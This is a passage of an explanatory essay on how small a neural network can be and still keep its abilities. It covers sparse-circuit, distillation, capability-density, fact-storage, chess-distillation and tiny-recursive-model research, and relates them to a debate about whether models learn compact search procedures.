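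They connect this to a question related to the dispute about search. If a model's generality comes from many varied circuits for particular tasks, researchers should be able to move the relevant ones into a small specialized model. If it comes from a single unified algorithm, a specialized model as strong as a general one may be hard to make. Their results don't settle which is right, since circuits for separate tasks can share neurons and a unified algorithm can be spread over many neurons.

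The success of the penalty that separated the parity skills is a reason to try training networks to be sparse from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other part of the network frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the network did rely on it.

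One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (such as neurons) and 9 connections. An early layer records where a quotation mark occurs and whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds that position and copies the type to the end of the text, where the closing mark goes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even many individual weights have an understandable role in the sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

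Circuits this small fit the idea that a large network can contain compact procedures, but ordinary training evidently doesn't produce the most compact ones. Gao and colleagues report that forcing a model of a given size to use fewer weights makes it worse at predicting code, and that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train. A model with few nonzero weights also doesn't necessarily have a short description, because the description must record each weight's position as well as its value. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, each position takes about 11 bits.

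A small circuit also doesn't have to be a search, or even a correct algorithm. Another circuit determines how many square brackets to write at the end of a Python list, which depends on whether the list sits inside another list. It needs only 7 nodes and 4 connections because it averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough, instead of counting them. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The compact solution here was a heuristic, but all 20 tasks require only a choice between two possible next tokens, so planning would not have helped much on any of them.

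## What distillation shows about how small a model can be

Pruning can only find a smaller network inside the one that training produced. In distillation, by contrast, the smaller network (the student) can compute the outputs of the larger one (the teacher) in a different way. In a 2022 comment on johnswentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov suggested that distillation could shrink GPT-3 perhaps twofold. This didn't settle the dispute about parameter volume, but it raises the question of how much smaller a large model could be and still have the same abilities. Much more evidence on that question has appeared since then.

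### What a student learns from its teacher

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In ordinary training, its loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In distillation, the student tries to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for one token as

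−τ² Σₐ pₐ log qₐ

where pₐ is the teacher's probability for token a and qₐ is the student's. The temperature τ divides both models' logits before they become probabilities. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.887, and the student could lower it to 0.802 by copying the teacher exactly. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the less likely tokens count for more. Distillation may work because the relative probabilities of wrong answers contain useful information, but researchers don't agree on the reason.

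When a student model does badly, that does not necessarily mean the task needs more parameters than the student has. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and found that as the teacher improved, a student of fixed size first got better and then got worse. They measured the student's loss on real text, not how well it copied the teacher. The students that did worse with a stronger teacher were therefore large enough to reach a lower loss, since students of the same size had done so with a weaker teacher. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this "capacity gap" to a difference in learning ability between teacher and student, which includes both what a model can represent and how well training can optimize it.

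A student can also fail because of its teacher's mistakes. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) mentions work in which plain distillation passed on wrong answers, and students did better once researchers corrected the teacher's outputs. So a student's failure doesn't show that the task needs more parameters, although a success does show that the student has enough. The same was true of the sparse networks Frankle and Carbin studied.

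The formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results includes no minimum size for the student. The student's loss falls smoothly towards the teacher's as the student gets more parameters and more data, so how small a model can be depends on how much extra loss one accepts. They also found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when the student's training budget is limited and the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Distillation can't beat ordinary training when both have enough data or computation, so it doesn't seem to find compact solutions that ordinary training would miss.

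### How far developers have shrunk their models

DistilBERT, an early success from 2019, had about 40 per cent fewer parameters than the language model BERT and kept about 97 per cent of its score on a set of language tests. It was smaller by a factor of about 1.7, which is close to Vendrov's figure for GPT-3.

Developers now often prune a model and then distil the original into what is left, so the student starts with some of the teacher's weights. One such method is Minitron. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies it to a Polish language model, reports that Minitron shrinks models by a factor of two to four using less than 3 per cent of the original training data. The resulting models score up to 16 per cent better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, than models of the same size trained from scratch.

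Shrinking a model usually worsens its performance, even at these modest factors. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) distilled a Romanian language model of 51.65 million parameters into one of 26.45 million. The developers chose the smaller size by looking for the heaviest pruning that kept the rise in loss within 20 to 30 per cent. This meant removing about half of the feed-forward layers' width and 30 per cent of the attention heads. Distillation was then meant to recover some of the lost performance.

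A student may perform worse than its teacher partly for reasons unrelated to its size. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) separates the effects of size and training by putting a full-sized copy of the teacher through the same training as the students, many of which have half the teacher's parameters. In an invented example, the copy agrees with 95 per cent of the teacher's answers and a student agrees with 88 per cent. Compression would then account for only the seven points between the copy and the student, and the training process would account for the other five.

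When developers shrink an existing model and want to keep most of its performance, they still typically make it two to four times smaller. Vendrov's estimate has held up fairly well for this kind of compression.

### GPT-3 against later small models

By contrast, small models that developers train on new data can outperform much larger, older models on the MMLU benchmark. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44 per cent, where guessing gives 25. Alibaba reported about 53 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B, a 2025 model with 0.6 billion parameters, almost 300 times fewer than GPT-3.

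Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the general trend. They trained a series of small reference models to estimate how test scores depend on size. They define a model's capability density as the size a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the model's actual size. MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, has 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with about 12 billion.

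An earlier version of the Densing Law study measured 29 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's announcement *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for a later version, which covered 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, the highest density would grow by a factor of about 170 over those 26 months.

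The rate may not apply for much longer, or to most models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters that matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on MMLU. That is a tenfold reduction in size in about three years, while doubling every 3.5 months would give a reduction of more than a thousandfold. Either the example is very conservative or progress has been much slower than the law implies.

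Compression explains little of this trend. Xiao and colleagues compared five compressed models with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original. Developers had made three of the other four by pruning and distilling Llama-3.1-8B, one of them with the Minitron method. If a model of 8 billion parameters performs like a reference model of 16 billion, a compressed version with 4 billion parameters and a lower density performs like a reference model of less than 8 billion, so it has lost more than half of its effective size. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers hadn't trained the compressed models for long enough. They attribute most of the rise in density to more and better training data. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Llama-3 trained on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens.

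This makes the comparison with GPT-3 a poor test of Vendrov's claim. The newer models learned from different data, some of which may resemble the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that many developers include instruction data in the first stage of training, which can contaminate the tests. Models with equal scores can also have different policies, since two models that each answer 44 of 100 questions correctly might have no correct answers in common. Vendrov asked how many parameters GPT-3's own policy needs, and a small model that beats GPT-3's score may be unable to reproduce most of what GPT-3 does. The comparison does show that a network needs far fewer than 175 billion parameters to get such scores.

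### How many facts fit into a parameter

Stored knowledge limits how far a model's policy can shrink, because a model can't work out arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's date of birth, and has to store them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit by training language models on invented biographies. They drew each detail at random from a fixed list, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained.

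The bits needed for one person follow from the lengths of those lists:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

These come to about 48 bits per person. The city where the person works adds nothing, because it depends on the employer. The largest dataset had 20 million people, and recording which of the 160 million possible names belong to them takes about 4 more bits per person. The whole dataset therefore contains about 52 × 20 million bits, or just over a billion.

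Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter if it meets each fact 1,000 times during training. A model would then need roughly 520 million parameters to store the facts about all 20 million people. If it meets each fact only 100 times, it stores about 1 bit per parameter and needs twice as many parameters. The 2-bit figure was the same for several architectures and for models of different depths and widths. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits didn't reduce it, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7.

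The capacity for facts also depends on the rest of the training data. When seven eighths of the tokens were useless text, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, at 100 exposures per fact. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. This may help explain why estimates for real knowledge differ so much. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters, with 100 passes through the data.

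Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained models on random strings instead of biographies. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models made little use of the extra precision. The figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's partly because Morris and colleagues counted any improvement in predicting a string as storage, while Allen-Zhu and Li were interested in facts that a model can use to answer questions.

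With real text, the models memorised their training examples until they were full, then memorised less and relied more on general patterns as the dataset grew. Double descent appeared when the data exceeded the model's capacity. This is fairly direct evidence for what Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019, that limited capacity favours compressed policies. Real language models are under strong pressure to compress. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, it has about 0.002 bits of storage per token. But this pressure favours reusable patterns of any kind, and a search routine is only one of them.

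These limits also show why Qwen3-0.6B can't be a compressed GPT-3. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold 350 billion bits and Qwen3-0.6B could hold 1.2 billion. Even if GPT-3 had used only 1 per cent of its capacity for facts, the smaller model wouldn't have room for them all.

Li tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently, using 1,400 questions that range from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Among 93 open models, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the densing law applied to facts, it would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Letting models reason before they answered raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, but didn't help with the most obscure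 facts.

Li concludes that improved training methods can compress skills such as reasoning and following instructions into fewer parameters, but can't do the same for facts. This fits the idea of a compact procedure inside a large store of knowledge better than any other result about model size. Li's choice of questions weakens this evidence somewhat. Li graded questions by which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favours questions on which size helps. But this doesn't obviously hide progress over time, since a newer small model that stored more facts would still have scored higher. The skills that did compress could also be bundles of good heuristics, because the test doesn't distinguish these from a general planner.

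### A chess network trained on a search program's judgements

A good chess move can be worked out, unlike a date of birth, so chess can show how much stored judgement can replace search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Ruoss and colleagues, distilled Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, into a transformer. Stockfish used search, with 50 milliseconds per move. The transformer learned to estimate how good each move is in a position, and it plays the move with the highest estimate.

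The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. The table's ratings come from a separate tournament between programs, so they aren't comparable with the Lichess figure.

| Player | Searches during play | Rating | Puzzles solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5 |
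| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0 |

The largest transformer is rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. By the usual rating formula, it would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against it. Extra parameters helped less as the model grew. Going from 9 to 136 million added 234 points, or about 60 per doubling, while the next doubling added 40. If every further doubling also added 40 points, the transformer would need about ten more, or roughly a thousand times as many parameters, to match its teacher. This extrapolation is crude, and part of the gap could be due to difficulty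 in training, as with any student model. Adding search to Leela's trained networks, by contrast, raised its rating by at least 440 points.

This supports one part of the compression argument. In chess, a short search routine can do the job of many parameters if the system can run it as often as it needs to. But the Leela and Stockfish searches run in ordinary programs that have loops, and a feedforward network has no loops.

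*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a 15-layer transformer from the Leela project, also plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone, without a separate search. Stored judgement can even recognize things that are hard to find by looking ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a 240-million-parameter network that recognized a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break down, and found the only move that drew the game. A program using search alone might have to look very far ahead to establish that the fortress would hold.

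These players still do some search. The transformer that learned from Stockfish estimates the value of each available move and plays the best, which is search in the narrow sense, though only one move deep. It may also look further ahead inside its layers, as Jenner and colleagues found that an earlier Leela network does. So we can't tell from its playing strength how many of its 270 million parameters store patterns and how many help it calculate.

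### Tiny networks that loop over their own answers

Other researchers have done the opposite, using very few weights many times over. *Less is More* (2025), by Jolicoeur-Martineau, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 5 to 7 million parameters. It keeps two sets of activations, one roughly representing its current answer and the other its working. Every cycle uses the same network, which first updates the working several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous working, and then uses the result to update the answer.

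The model scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) compares this with 40.3 per cent for an earlier looping model with 27 million parameters, which had done better than many commercial language models of its time.

Reusing weights also worked better than adding them. When Jolicoeur-Martineau cut the network from four layers to two and added loops to keep the computation about the same, accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles rose from 79.5 to 87.4 per cent, with half the parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation is that larger networks overfit when there is little data. The result also fits Vendrov's view of recurrence.

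Later work suggests that looping contributes less to the ARC results than it seems to. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined the trained model that the benchmark's organizers had verified. The model reached most of its performance after the first step of recursion. A substantial part of the score came from running the model on many altered versions of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. The model also depended completely on a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, that identifies each puzzle.

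That embedding matters because, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, these models don't see a puzzle's examples when they solve it. They train beforehand on the examples, including those from the test puzzles, though not on the answers to the test questions. The embedding is the only link between the examples and the final question. So the model infers the rule largely during training, through gradient descent, and not by running a compact procedure on a new puzzle. This is a real ability, but it is weak evidence that a few million parameters can hold a general reasoner.

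When *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) appeared, tiny recursive models had reached only single-digit or low double-digit scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The paper adapted a trained model to new puzzles and found that this required updating the network's weights as well as the embeddings. The model had learned when to stop looping on its training puzzles, but this didn't carry over to new ones.

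The Sudoku result is less open to these objections, because every Sudoku follows the same rules and the model can learn them once. But a network could solve a Sudoku by repeatedly correcting a single grid, without comparing alternatives, and its accuracy doesn't show which method it uses.
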